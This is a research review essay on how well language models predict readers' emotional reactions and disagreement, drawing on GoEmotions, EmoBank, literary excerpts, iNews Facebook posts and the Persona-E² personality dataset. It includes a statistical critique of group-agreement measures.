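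The extra labels lean towards negative emotions. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose "disapproval" 18, 16 and 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose "neutral" 12, 4 and 14 points less often. Only eleven of the 27 emotions are negative, but they make up between half and nearly two-thirds of the extra labels. The instruction to select everything that applies can explain why these models named more emotions, but not why so many of the extra ones were negative. Qwen3-8B instead chose "neutral" 16 points more often than people did.

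### How much of the gap is chance

Each comment had an average of only 3.58 annotators, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), so the human distribution is a rough estimate. Suppose that 40 per cent of all possible annotators would label a comment "annoyance", and 20 per cent each would choose "anger", "disapproval" and "neutral". Three annotators cannot reproduce those proportions. Two might choose "annoyance" and one "anger", for example. A model that gave those exact proportions would still show an average divergence of 0.26 from three annotators and 0.16 from five.

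Chance matters less for clearer comments. If 80 per cent of people would choose one emotion and 20 per cent another, a perfect model's expected divergence from three annotators is 0.08. Over a mixture of clear and unclear comments, chance might produce a divergence of about 0.1 to 0.25, which is one sixth to one half of what Inoshita and colleagues observed, depending on the model and on how divided people are. Chance cannot explain the results for unanimous comments, because a perfect model's divergence would be only 0.11 even if a fifth of the population would have disagreed with the annotators.

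RoBERTa's 0.30 also indicates the limit, since RoBERTa was compared with the same few annotators. But it may have had an unfair advantage, because its training set contains 43,410 of the 54,263 comments on which at least two annotators agreed, and Inoshita and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those comments from the test.

Chance affects the entropy correlation even more. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. Entropy estimated from only three of these people had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of the full group. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with twenty. A model that predicted the full group's entropy exactly would therefore score only about 0.44 against three annotators on that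 task.

The figure for 28 emotion labels may differ, but RoBERTa's 0.47 suggests that it is roughly similar. The general models' scores of 0.20 to 0.24 are therefore about half of what they could realistically achieve, which is still too low for a researcher to use them to predict which texts will divide readers.

### Asking the model how many people would disagree

Drawing repeated answers may also be a poor way to find out what a model can predict about disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared drawing ten answers from a model with asking it directly what proportion of annotators would choose a label. Their tests included three yes-or-no tasks made from GoEmotions, one each for whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion.

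In 120 paired comparisons, with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, the direct question tracked the variance of human labels more closely than repeated answers did in 95 per cent of cases and came nearer to the human proportions in 92.5 per cent. Repeated answers were usually better only for predicting the majority label. Inoshita and colleagues relied on repeated answers, so their results probably understate what their four models could have predicted.

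Even when asked directly, general models predicted disagreement less well than models trained on human labels. On the three GoEmotions tasks, DeBERTa, a small trained model, predicted the variance of human labels with correlations of 0.34, 0.53 and 0.29. The best general models, from a group with up to 671 billion parameters, reached 0.27, 0.44 and 0.18. Larger models tended to do better, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement.

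Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse on contested texts than ordinary chat models. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning model wrote mainly about the labelling guidelines, as if everybody would apply them alike, while the chat model discussed people with different backgrounds. Asking a chat model to reason step by step improved its predictions, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

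An estimated proportion is a limited way to simulate an audience. If a model estimates that 30 per cent of readers will find a headline upsetting, a newsroom still does not know which readers those are.

### Emotions with obvious words

Inoshita and colleagues found that the models agreed with annotators much more on some emotions than on others. Across comments, the correlation between the models' rates and the annotators' rates was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. A comment that expresses gratitude usually contains a word such as "thanks", while approval often depends on what the writer is replying to.

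To test this explanation, they gave each emotion a score for how openly words reveal it. The score combines two measures: how similar the emotion's name is to the comments labeled with it, and how many of those comments contain a word that a standard emotion dictionary lists for it. Across the 28 categories, the score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people. The dictionary measure alone correlated at 0.28, which could be due to chance.

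Unreliable human labels may also explain the pattern. Demszky and colleagues report that annotators agreed with one another most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness. The models also did well on gratitude and admiration, and badly on grief and nervousness. If three annotators can't agree on whether a comment expresses nervousness, their labels are noisy, and no model can match them closely. Inoshita and colleagues did not separate the effect of unreliable labels from that of obvious words.

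The EmoBank results show a similar contrast between scales. The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for both arousal and dominance. Human raters also agreed most on valence, but by a much smaller margin. Buechel and Hahn found that individual raters of reader emotion correlated with the average at 0.74 for valence, 0.60 for arousal and 0.57 for dominance. These figures are somewhat too high because each average includes the rater's own answer. Even so, the best model is close to a human rater on valence and far below one on arousal and dominance.

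### Correcting the labels afterwards

A researcher who has human labels for some texts can use them to correct a model's answers on others. Inoshita and colleagues tried three corrections on the GoEmotions comments, each time learning the correction from four-fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest:

- Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all of a model's distributions more or less even. It reduced the divergence by 1 to 4 per cent.
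- Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion, such as the surplus of "disapproval". It reduced the divergence by 5 to 11 per cent for three models but increased it by 8 per cent for Qwen3-8B.
- Isotonic regression learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the expected human rate and never slopes downwards. It reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 per cent for three models and increased it by 4 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

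Even with the best correction for each model, the divergence stayed between 0.45 and 0.52, well above RoBERTa's 0.30. All three correction methods treat two comments alike if the model gave the same answers to both, so they can remove a model's overuse of "disapproval" but can't identify the comments where it misread a joke as a complaint. Even for the three models that improved after isotonic regression, the divergence stayed the same or rose on more than a third of the comments.

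### Readers of literary excerpts

Su and colleagues measured the feelings that people report as they read, which the GoEmotions and EmoBank comparisons do not. In June 2026, 81 adults in two classes at a Beijing university read excerpts from literary works, mostly fiction and mostly in Chinese translation. Each of the 39 excerpts had seven consecutive segments of about a hundred characters. After every segment, the readers rated their valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. They were not to read ahead or change earlier answers. Each person read between one and ten excerpts, which gave 9,020 ratings and an average of eleven readers per excerpt.

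The models were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each received one segment at a time and gave its three ratings before seeing the next. It could use the earlier segments and its own earlier answers, as a person could. Su and colleagues then correlated the model's seven ratings with the readers' average ratings for the same seven segments. A high correlation means the model's ratings rise and fall where the readers' do. The table gives the median over the 39 excerpts.

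| Compared with the readers' average | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.636 | 0.628 | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.629 | 0.573 | 0.416 |
| A typical reader (against the other readers) | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.330 |
| Average course of the other 38 excerpts | 0.167 | 0.470 | 0.268 |
| Emotive words in each segment | 0.259 | 0.252 | – |

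All three models follow the readers' average more closely than a typical reader does. The dominance results are the least certain, because the readers were invited to put themselves in the situation and the models were not.

Su and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol in late July, weeks after collecting the ratings, so the ratings were almost certainly not in its training data, though some of the literary works may well have been. By contrast, the GoEmotions labels have been public since 2020.

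### Position in the story and emotive words

A model could get a good correlation without following the story, because arousal builds up in a similar way across many excerpts. Average arousal rose from 5.03 after the first segment to 5.71 after the sixth, then fell slightly. To test how much this pattern explains, Su and colleagues predicted each excerpt's ratings from the average course of the other 38. This prediction uses nothing from the excerpt itself, yet its correlation for arousal is 0.470. Much of the models' apparent success on arousal could therefore come from predicting the usual rise.

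A model's output might also depend on single words. Su and colleagues took a list of 5,465 Chinese words rated for valence and arousal and averaged the ratings of the listed words in each segment, which gave correlations of about 0.25. Word ratings can be misleading when, for example, a passage full of threatening words describes how a danger ends.

The models did better than either control alone or both combined. Their correlations with the readers' changes in valence and arousal from one segment to the next were 0.17 to 0.33 higher than those of the combined control. The advantage is secure for valence but less certain for arousal, where it could disappear with a different selection of readers and excerpts.

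In a stricter test, Su and colleagues subtracted from the readers' ratings everything that position and emotive words could predict (for dominance, position only). They then checked whether a model's ratings of an excerpt matched the remainder for that excerpt better than the remainders for the 38 others. For every model and every scale, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.57 higher for the right excerpt than for the typical wrong one. But the right excerpt was the best match of all 39 in only 8 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent expected from guessing. The models' ratings reflect something specific to each text, but rarely enough to identify the text.

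The most intuitive evidence comes from turns in the story. Su and colleagues picked out the points where the readers' average moved by at least half a point in the opposite direction to the general pattern. The models' ratings moved in the readers' direction at:

- 69 to 76 per cent of 58 such turns in valence
- 61 to 68 per cent of 41 turns in arousal
- 53 to 67 per cent of 43 turns in dominance

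For valence this is clearly better than chance, but 53 per cent on only 43 turns is not. Results were similar for turns that went against the emotive words, where the models were right 61 to 68 per cent of the time for valence and 54 to 73 per cent for arousal.

### The right shape at the wrong level

The models did worse at matching the level of the ratings, which correlation doesn't measure. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings were on average 0.71 points too low for valence, 0.44 for arousal and 0.69 for dominance. Its typical error for valence was 1.29 points, whereas a typical reader differed from the average of the others by 0.99. So GPT-5.6-sol's valence ratings correlate better with readers' ratings than a typical reader's do, but are further from them in value. Claude Opus 4.8 had smaller errors than GPT-5.6-sol on all three scales.

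The control that combined position and emotive words had a typical error of 0.71 for valence and 0.49 for arousal, lower than any of the models, because its predictions stayed near the middle of the scale, where most average ratings lie. One of the models would still be more useful to an editor who wants to know where a chapter becomes tense. To predict how unpleasant readers will find the ending, the editor would first need some human ratings to correct the overall level of the model's ratings.

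### Why matching the average says nothing about the spread

GPT-5.6-sol had a higher correlation than the typical reader on 69 per cent of the excerpts for valence, 82 per cent for arousal and 79 per cent for dominance. Its task is easier than the reader's, so this does not make it a better reader. Suppose three people rate the valence of a passage as 2, 5 and 8. Those who answered 2 and 8 each differ from the average of the other two by 4.5 points. A model that answers 5 matches the average of all three exactly, just as it would if all three had answered 5.

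Averaging the readers' ratings removes much of the personal variation present in each reader's ratings. For arousal, even the general pattern of the other excerpts, which doesn't require reading the text, was closer to the readers' average than a typical reader was (0.470 against 0.274).

A better standard is how well two halves of the readers match each other. Su and colleagues found that the halves' average ratings had correlations of 0.597 for valence, 0.409 for arousal and 0.411 for dominance. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could be expected to have with the average of the whole group:

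highest expected correlation = √(2r / (1 + r))

This gives about 0.86 for valence and 0.76 for both arousal and dominance. GPT-5.6-sol's scores of 0.725, 0.607 and 0.618 are roughly four-fifths as high. By this standard, it is good at predicting the average course of feeling, with some room for improvement.

These figures do not measure differences between readers. Each model rated each excerpt only once, so there is no simulated spread to compare with the real one. The real spread was considerable, with a typical reader differing from the average of the others by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Su and colleagues also did not measure personality, so their data cannot show whether anxious and calm readers followed different courses.

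Using several different models may not supply the missing variety either. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models choose the most important sentences in 120 web documents. After allowing for the position and length of the sentences, two models typically agreed more than twice as much as two people who had highlighted the same pages for their own purposes (0.093 against 0.040). For a pair of leading models, the difference from human readers halved but did not disappear when the researchers trimmed the models' choices at random, as they had trimmed the readers'.

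## British readers of news posts: the iNews dataset

iNews is a set of reactions to British news posts on Facebook. Unlike the Reddit comments and the literary excerpts, it comes with a personality score for each reader. Hu and Collier collected these scores and then tested whether language models predict a reader's rating better when given that reader's answers to a long questionnaire.

### What the readers saw and reported

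The 2,899 posts come from three periods of about three weeks in 2024: before the general election campaign, during it, and between the election and the Paris Olympics. The outlets range from the BBC and the *Financial Times* to the *Daily Star*. Readers saw each post as a screenshot with its headline, picture and reaction counts, but without comments. In a pilot study of ten posts, 20 people who saw screenshots gave an average valence rating of 3.03, while 20 who saw only the headlines gave 3.35.

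Hu and Collier recruited 291 readers online, with quotas for age, sex, politics and region. Each reader rated about 50 posts, and each post had about five readers. For every post, readers rated their own valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7 and chose one of seven emotions or "neutral". They also reported how relevant the post was to them, how likely they were to share it, and whether the picture or the words had affected them more.

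Before seeing any posts, the readers answered questions about:

- their age, income, education, work and politics
- their news habits and their trust in twelve news organisations
- their personality, using the ten-statement Big Five test
- their emotional reactivity, with four statements such as "My negative feelings feel very intense"
- their current mood

They also took a three-question reasoning test. Hu and Collier turned all this into 47 reader variables.

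Readers of the same post agreed moderately about valence and little about the other scales. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for valence, 0.20 for dominance and 0.15 for arousal.

### What explains a reader's arousal

Hu and Collier ran their regressions on arousal only. The table shows how much of the variance in arousal ratings each combination of facts explains. "Reader identity" means the regression estimates a separate average arousal level for each reader, whatever the reason readers differ.

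| Facts in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The post and the 47 reader variables | 28.6% |
| The post and reader identity | 31.7% |
| The post, the 47 variables and the reader's ratings of three standard texts | 32.8% |
| The post, the 47 variables and reader identity | 37.7% |

The 47 variables account for 15.2 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the post does. In the ten datasets of Hu and Collier's 2024 study, facts about raters explained at most 11 per cent.

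The gain for prediction is smaller than these percentages suggest. The typical size of an error depends on the square root of the unexplained variance:

error with the 47 variables / error with the post alone = √((1 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.131)) ≈ 0.91

A persona prompt that used the 47 variables as effectively as the regression does would therefore reduce the typical error by about 9 per cent. Knowing each reader's average level would reduce it by about 11 per cent.

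A language model could in principle do better, because the regression assumes that a trait shifts a reader's arousal by the same amount on every post. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, give a counterexample from iNews. One reader rated their arousal 2 after a *Guardian* post about sustainable holidays and 4 after a *Daily Star* post about an emotional television farewell. Another reader rated theirs 4 and 2 after the same posts. A fixed difference between the two readers can't explain both results, but someone who knew what each of them cares about might have predicted them.

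All the facts in the table together leave more than 60 per cent of the variance unexplained. Some of it comes from such combinations of reader and post, and some is chance variation in how people answer. Researchers cannot separate the two in iNews because no reader rated the same post twice. When Hu and Collier asked 20 of the readers what had shaped their reactions, several mentioned experiences that the questionnaire does not cover. One described growing up during the Cold War, and others reacted more strongly to stories that resembled their own lives.

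The figure of 15.2 per cent is probably too high. Reader identity already includes every lasting difference between readers, so adding the 47 variables should have left the total at 31.7 per cent, but it rose to 37.7 per cent. Hu and Collier discuss a similar excess in another of their regressions and suggest that the method underestimates how much reader identity explains. Overfitting seems a likelier explanation. With only 291 readers and 47 variables, many with several possible answers, a regression will fit some chance patterns. If the extra six points are overfitting, the variables explain less than 10 per cent of the variance. A test on new readers would show whether they are.

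### The share due to personality

Hu and Collier do not report a combined figure for the Big Five, but their appendix lists the ten variables with the largest partial eta-squared. This measure compares the variance that one variable explains with the variance that the whole regression leaves unexplained:

partial eta-squared = variance due to the variable / (variance due to the variable + unexplained variance)

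Personal income has the largest partial share, 0.010, followed by agreeableness with 0.009. Neuroticism has 0.008 and extraversion 0.007. Openness and conscientiousness are not among the top ten, so neither can be above about 0.007. The five traits together therefore account for between 2.4 and 3.8 per cent. This total is rough because partial shares do not add up exactly and leave out whatever the traits have in common with the other variables. Neuroticism, for instance, overlaps with the statements about intense negative feelings. The short personality test also understates the traits' influence.

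Still, a prompt with only Big Five scores would omit most of the information that helped the regression. The measure also has no sign, so it does not show whether readers higher in neuroticism felt more or less activated by the news.

### Predicting the ratings of thirty readers

For the prediction test, Hu and Collier picked 30 readers at random. They set aside 32 ratings from each as possible examples and tested seven models on the remaining 579 ratings, again only for arousal. In the persona prompt, they told the model it was from the United Kingdom and listed the questions with that reader's answers. The model then received a post and had to reply with a number from 1 to 7. Five of the models could take the post as a screenshot. For the text version, Hu and Collier used Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each picture.

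The table compares each model with and without the reader's answers.

| Model | Exact accuracy, text | Mean absolute error, text | Exact accuracy, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.4% → 36.4% | 1.03 → 0.91 | 37.0% → 39.6% |
| Grok-2 | 29.5% → 36.6% | 1.10 → 0.91 | 34.0% → 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6% → 37.3% | 1.16 → 0.94 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.2% → 38.0% | 0.98 → 0.89 | – |
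| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.5% → 36.4% | 1.14 → 0.90 | 23.7% → 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 32.8% → 34.7% | 0.99 → 0.92 | 37.0% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% → 27.5% | 0.98 → 1.03 | 35.4% → 36.8% |

The description usually raised accuracy, by up to seven percentage points, but it made GPT-4o less accurate on text. With 579 ratings, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The best model was exactly right only two times in five. Within-one accuracy was much higher, at 75 to 82 per cent for text with a description, but Hu and Collier warn that always guessing the average would do about as well on this measure.

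### Why some of the gain may have nothing to do with the reader

Several models improved by more than the reader variables can easily explain. The error fell by 21 per cent for Llama 3.2 90B, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 17 per cent for Grok-2, whereas the regression suggests a gain of about 9 per cent. These models also started with the largest errors. With a description, all the models except GPT-4o had errors between 0.89 and 0.94 on text.

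One likely reason is that the description corrected the overall level of the model's ratings. If a model rates most posts as more exciting than readers do, a prompt that makes it answer more moderately will improve its predictions for every reader. The persona prompt also gave the reader's nationality, which the plain prompt did not.

Shi and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, on the same 579 ratings and then corrected its answers with a single rule learned from other ratings. The rule is the same for all readers and might, for example, turn every 6 into a 5. With the correction and no description, the model's error on text was 0.89, as low as the best error in Hu and Collier's text experiment. Adding the description lowered it only to 0.88.

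Neither Hu and Collier nor Shi and colleagues report swapping in another reader's answers, which would be the direct check. They also did not give models the Big Five scores without the rest of the questionnaire, so their results do not show how well models would do with those scores alone.

### A reader's past ratings

Besides describing a reader to a model, researchers can show it how that reader rated other posts. Hu and Collier tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, using up to 32 of each reader's past ratings. The table gives the results for text.

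| Past ratings shown | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description | Error without description | Error with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 36.4% | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 31.6% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 35.1% | 36.1% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 39.7% | 42.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 42.1% | 44.4% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Eight past ratings helped about as much as the whole questionnaire and sixteen helped more, but four were too few. When the model already had a description, adding four ratings made it less accurate, perhaps because it gave too much weight to a few noisy ratings. With 32 ratings, the description still added 2.3 points, compared with 7 points with none. Past ratings therefore seem to provide much of what the questionnaire contributes.

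The examples helped less with screenshots. Without a description, accuracy rose only from 37.0 per cent with no examples to 39.2 per cent with 32.

The regression also supports this. Before the main task, each reader had rated three short texts from a standard collection used in emotion research. Adding those ratings to the 47 variables explained another 4.1 per cent of the variance.

Past ratings may help so much partly because they show how a person uses the scale. Two readers may feel equally stirred by a story, but one usually rates that feeling 5 and the other 4. A model that picks up this habit will predict the ratings better even if it has learned nothing more about the feelings. Some of the benefit may not be specific to the reader, since 32 ratings also show the model what typical answers look like. Giving the model 32 ratings from a different reader would show how much of the benefit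 comes from this.

A newsroom could collect past ratings from its subscribers, but a health agency that wants to simulate people it has never contacted has no such ratings and must rely on descriptions of them.

### Newer models

Hu and Collier tested models from 2024 and early 2025. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues tested newer ones on the same 579 ratings and included dominance and valence. The table shows the mean absolute error on text, without and with a description of the reader. Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering.

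| Model | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 1.14 → 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.03 → 1.04 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 1.05 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.24 → 1.24 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 1.26 → 0.99 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.98 → 1.04 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 1.04 → 0.99 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 1.07 → 0.94 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.97 → 2.29 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 1.07 → 0.93 |
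| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.77 → 0.93 | 1.04 → 1.03 |

The description clearly helped only GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash on arousal. It lowered every model's error on valence, though barely for Qwen3.5-9B. The original experiment tested arousal, the scale on which descriptions now seem to help least.

The valence result held when Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with screenshots on three other sets of 498 to 1,676 ratings. In every set, the description reduced the valence error of all six large models that accept images. Its effect on arousal depended on the model. The description improved the predictions of GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every set, and worsened those of GPT-4o, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash in every set.

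The reason descriptions help with valence is less clear. The models may be using the information about each reader, or the description may again correct the general level of their answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, the general correction without a description reduced the valence error from 1.04 to 0.97, while corrected answers with a description had an error of 1.03. Shi and colleagues did not apply the correction to the larger models, which may use descriptions better.

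The newer models show no obvious progress on arousal. The lowest error among them is GPT-5.6-sol's 0.89, while Hu and Collier reported 0.84 for Gemini 1.5 Pro with screenshots and descriptions. The two experiments are not fully comparable, since GPT-4o was tested in both and had a higher error in the later one (1.04 against 0.89 with screenshots and descriptions). But the newer models may also have had an advantage, because some of the 11,320 released ratings reported in *iNews Facebook Post Screenshots* could have entered their training data.

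GLM-5.3's error on arousal is about twice that of the other models, but it does as well as they do on the other two scales. It may have rated something other than arousal, or its arousal ratings may have been far too high or too low overall.

### Training a model to compare readers

Shi and colleagues obtained a lower arousal error by training a small model called SubJudge. They first had five large models make 232,009 comparisons, judging either which of two posts would arouse a reader more or which of two readers a post would arouse more. They combined these judgments into a ranking using Elo, the rating system from chess, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce it. Finally, they used 600 human ratings to convert SubJudge's scores to the seven-point scale.

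SubJudge predicted arousal from the text and a description of the reader with an error of 0.75 and an accuracy of 42.3 per cent. This is close to what Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved with 32 past ratings from each reader. On valence, SubJudge's error was 0.94, higher than the 0.89 of GPT-5.4, which had no special training.

The 600 human ratings came from the same 30 readers as the test, though not from the same posts, and the other models did not have such ratings. To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues corrected the answers of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B with the same ratings used for SubJudge. SubJudge still had the lower arousal error, 0.74 against 0.88. It also did well on arousal with 59 readers who were not in its training data, with an error of 0.83 against 1.02 for GPT-5.6-sol. So training on comparisons seems to teach a model something that a persona prompt alone does not bring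 out.

### Disagreement about the same post

A model can predict individual readers' answers with low error without reproducing how much those answers vary. Neither Hu and Collier nor Shi and colleagues compared the variation among simulated readers with the variation among real ones.

The five judges' comparisons are more relevant to the question. Shi and colleagues checked the resulting ranking against human ratings for all pairs whose human ratings differed. The ranking matched the human order for 71 per cent of pairs on arousal, 75 per cent on dominance and 78 per cent on valence, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But most of these pairs involve different posts as well as different readers, so a model can often order them correctly by recognising that a war report upsets people more than a film review does.

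Shi and colleagues do compare pairs of people who judged the same item in another dataset, in which 100 Americans rated how harmful various requests to an AI assistant were. The predicted order of the two people's ratings was right 73 per cent of the time. The same figure for iNews would show how well models can predict which of two readers will react more strongly to a given post.

A researcher could also use the released ratings to test for overshoot, by running Hu and Collier's regression on both simulated and real arousal ratings. Pooling nearly 3,000 posts would give a good estimate of how much people with similar traits still differ, even with only about five readers per post.

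## Readers with measured personalities: the Persona-E² dataset

Each iNews post had only a few readers. In Persona-E², which Yang and colleagues released in 2026, the same 36 people read every text. Each took Big Five and MBTI tests and labelled 3,111 short texts with one of seven feelings, for a total of 111,996 labels. Yang and colleagues then tested whether five language models predicted the labels better when given the readers' Big Five scores.

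### The readers

Yang and colleagues recruited the readers, 21 men and 15 women aged 18 to 25, through university channels in China. The readers took a Big Five test with 120 statements, so it measured each trait much more precisely than the ten-statement version in iNews. The researchers rescaled every trait score to run from 0 to 1.

For each text, the readers answered the question "How would you feel when reading this event?" by choosing anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. The researchers trained them to report their own feeling even if they thought most people would feel differently. Persona-E² therefore measures reader emotion directly, unlike GoEmotions and EmoBank. Software checked for signs of carelessness, such as implausibly fast answers or the same label many times in a row, and readers had to redo labels that the researchers confirmed as careless.

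Almost half of the texts are news items from Chinese and English-language outlets. The rest are social media posts and accounts of everyday life. In one account, a woman can't go on a planned holiday, and her boyfriend tells her not to get a refund because he will take somebody else. The readers saw English texts next to a Chinese translation.

The dataset has many labels but only 36 readers, which limits what it can show about personality. Each reader has only one personality, so a test of whether anxious people choose more negative labels has 36 cases, however many texts they read. With 36 people, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The largest link between a trait and an emotion in Donovan and colleagues' film experiment was 0.27, and reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes nearly 200 people.

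### How a model chose the events

Yang and colleagues began with 76,773 texts and used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to look for those likely to divide personalities. The model rated each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which the researchers combined as follows:

score = 0.35 × personality variability + 0.30 × emotional arousal + 0.20 × relevance + 0.15 × implicitness

Personality variability, which has the largest weight, is the model's estimate of how differently people with different traits would react. Implicitness is high when a text suggests a feeling without naming it. The instructions for everyday-life texts were to give higher scores to ambiguous, "Rorschach-like" stories and lower scores to stories that would move everyone in the same way. The instructions for news were to ignore differences due to politics or region.

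The minimum score for a text ranged from 3.5 to 4.7, depending on its source, and 6,348 candidates met it. Five experts then removed texts that contained factual errors or hate speech or were poorly translated, which left the final 3,111.

If the model guessed well, personality will seem to matter more in Persona-E² than in ordinary reading. Nobody knows how well it guessed, because the readers did not label any of the rejected texts. The selection also makes the dataset a poor source for estimating how much readers usually disagree.

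### Agreement among similar readers

To test whether people with similar personalities react alike, Yang and colleagues used K-means clustering to sort the readers into six groups by their Big Five scores. In every group, readers agreed with each other more than with readers outside the group, by 8 to 26 percentage points. They conclude that personality shapes disagreement about emotion.

However, the gap is largest in the smallest groups and shrinks almost perfectly in step as groups get larger. The last column of the table gives the gap expected for groups of the same size if personality had no effect, under assumptions explained below.

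| Readers in group | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1% | 35.1% | 26.0 | about 25 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 37.6% | 20.0 | about 20 |
| 5 | 54.8% | 37.1% | 17.7 | about 16 |
| 6 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 14.4 | about 13 |
| 7 | 57.3% | 43.4% | 13.9 | about 11 |
| 11 | 49.4% | 41.1% | 8.3 | about 6 |

Yang and colleagues call their measure "Top-1 agreement" but give no formula for it. In one of their figures it is the share of a group's votes that go to the group's most common emotion, averaged over events. This share tends to be higher in a small group. Suppose that readers in general choose the seven labels with probabilities of 40, 20, 15, 10, 8, 5 and 2 per cent, and that three of them answer independently. All three choose the same label 7.7 per cent of the time, exactly two do so 49.4 per cent of the time, and all three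 differ 42.9 per cent of the time. The average share of the top label is therefore:

0.077 × 100% + 0.494 × 67% + 0.429 × 33% ≈ 55%

No label has a probability above 40 per cent, yet the three readers seem to agree 55 per cent of the time. With only three votes, two people who happen to pick the same label make a majority, and the measure then uses that label. Outsiders had no part in choosing it, and on average only 26 per cent of them would pick it. Three people with nothing in common would therefore show a gap of 29 points over outsiders.

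The chance column uses the same reasoning with probabilities of 50, 20, 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, and breaks ties at random. The 50 per cent comes from Yang and colleagues' remark that the group of three agreed 11.5 points more than the overall baseline, which puts the baseline at about 49.6 per cent. For three readers, this method gives 60 per cent agreement inside the group and 35 per cent with outsiders, almost exactly the reported figures.

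The researchers say that they equalised sample sizes between insiders and outsiders. They probably drew as many outsiders as insiders and counted how many chose the insider group's most common label, which leaves the bias in place. Drawing three outsiders and counting the share who chose those outsiders' own most common label would remove the bias. But the top label among three people always has at least a third of the votes, so the reported 35.1 per cent would mean that three outsiders gave three different answers to about 95 per cent of events, which is not credible when half of all readers typically choose the same label. The researchers also mention "pairs" of readers. If agreement meant how often two people chose the same label, group size would not create a gap, but then it would be a strange coincidence that the figures follow the chance values so closely.

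Larger groups also have smaller gaps when readers are grouped in other ways. Among MBTI types, the three types with three readers each have gaps of 23 to 27 points, the type with four readers has a gap of 19, the one with five has 18, and the one with nine has 10. The gap is hard to attribute to personality because it depends much more on the number of readers in a group than on the personality test used to form it.

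Yang and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the number of groups. With K-means, the average gap rose from 10.5 points with three groups to 23.1 with nine. Because the gap was always positive, they concluded that it was not an artefact of the clustering. But random groups would also have a positive gap every time, and nine groups average only four readers each, compared with twelve for three groups.

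Subtracting the chance values leaves zero to three points. This remainder may be a real effect of personality, or it may be an error in the approximation, because real events vary in how much they divide people.

### Shuffling the profiles

A method from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) could settle the matter. *GRASP* studied whether people of the same sex, age or ethnic group agree about unsafe chatbot conversations and offensive posts. One of its measures, "plurality size", is the same vote share that Yang and colleagues appear to use. To test whether a group's agreement could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues leave every label in place, shuffle the raters' demographic profiles at random many times, and recalculate the agreement each time. A real group counts as unusually united only if few of the shuffled groups agree as much.

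A shuffled group of three has the same bias from its size as a real group of three, so comparing them cancels out the bias. Shuffling also preserves each person's habits, such as a tendency to answer "neutral". *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applies the same kind of test to groups defined by politics and sex. Since Yang and colleagues have published their data, anyone could run the test on the 36 readers by shuffling their Big Five scores.

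### Claims about particular traits

Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between a group's average openness and its "neutralization rate", which is how often its members felt neutral about events that left most readers with a positive or negative feeling. They suggest that open people moderate their emotions by thinking about events in more complex ways.

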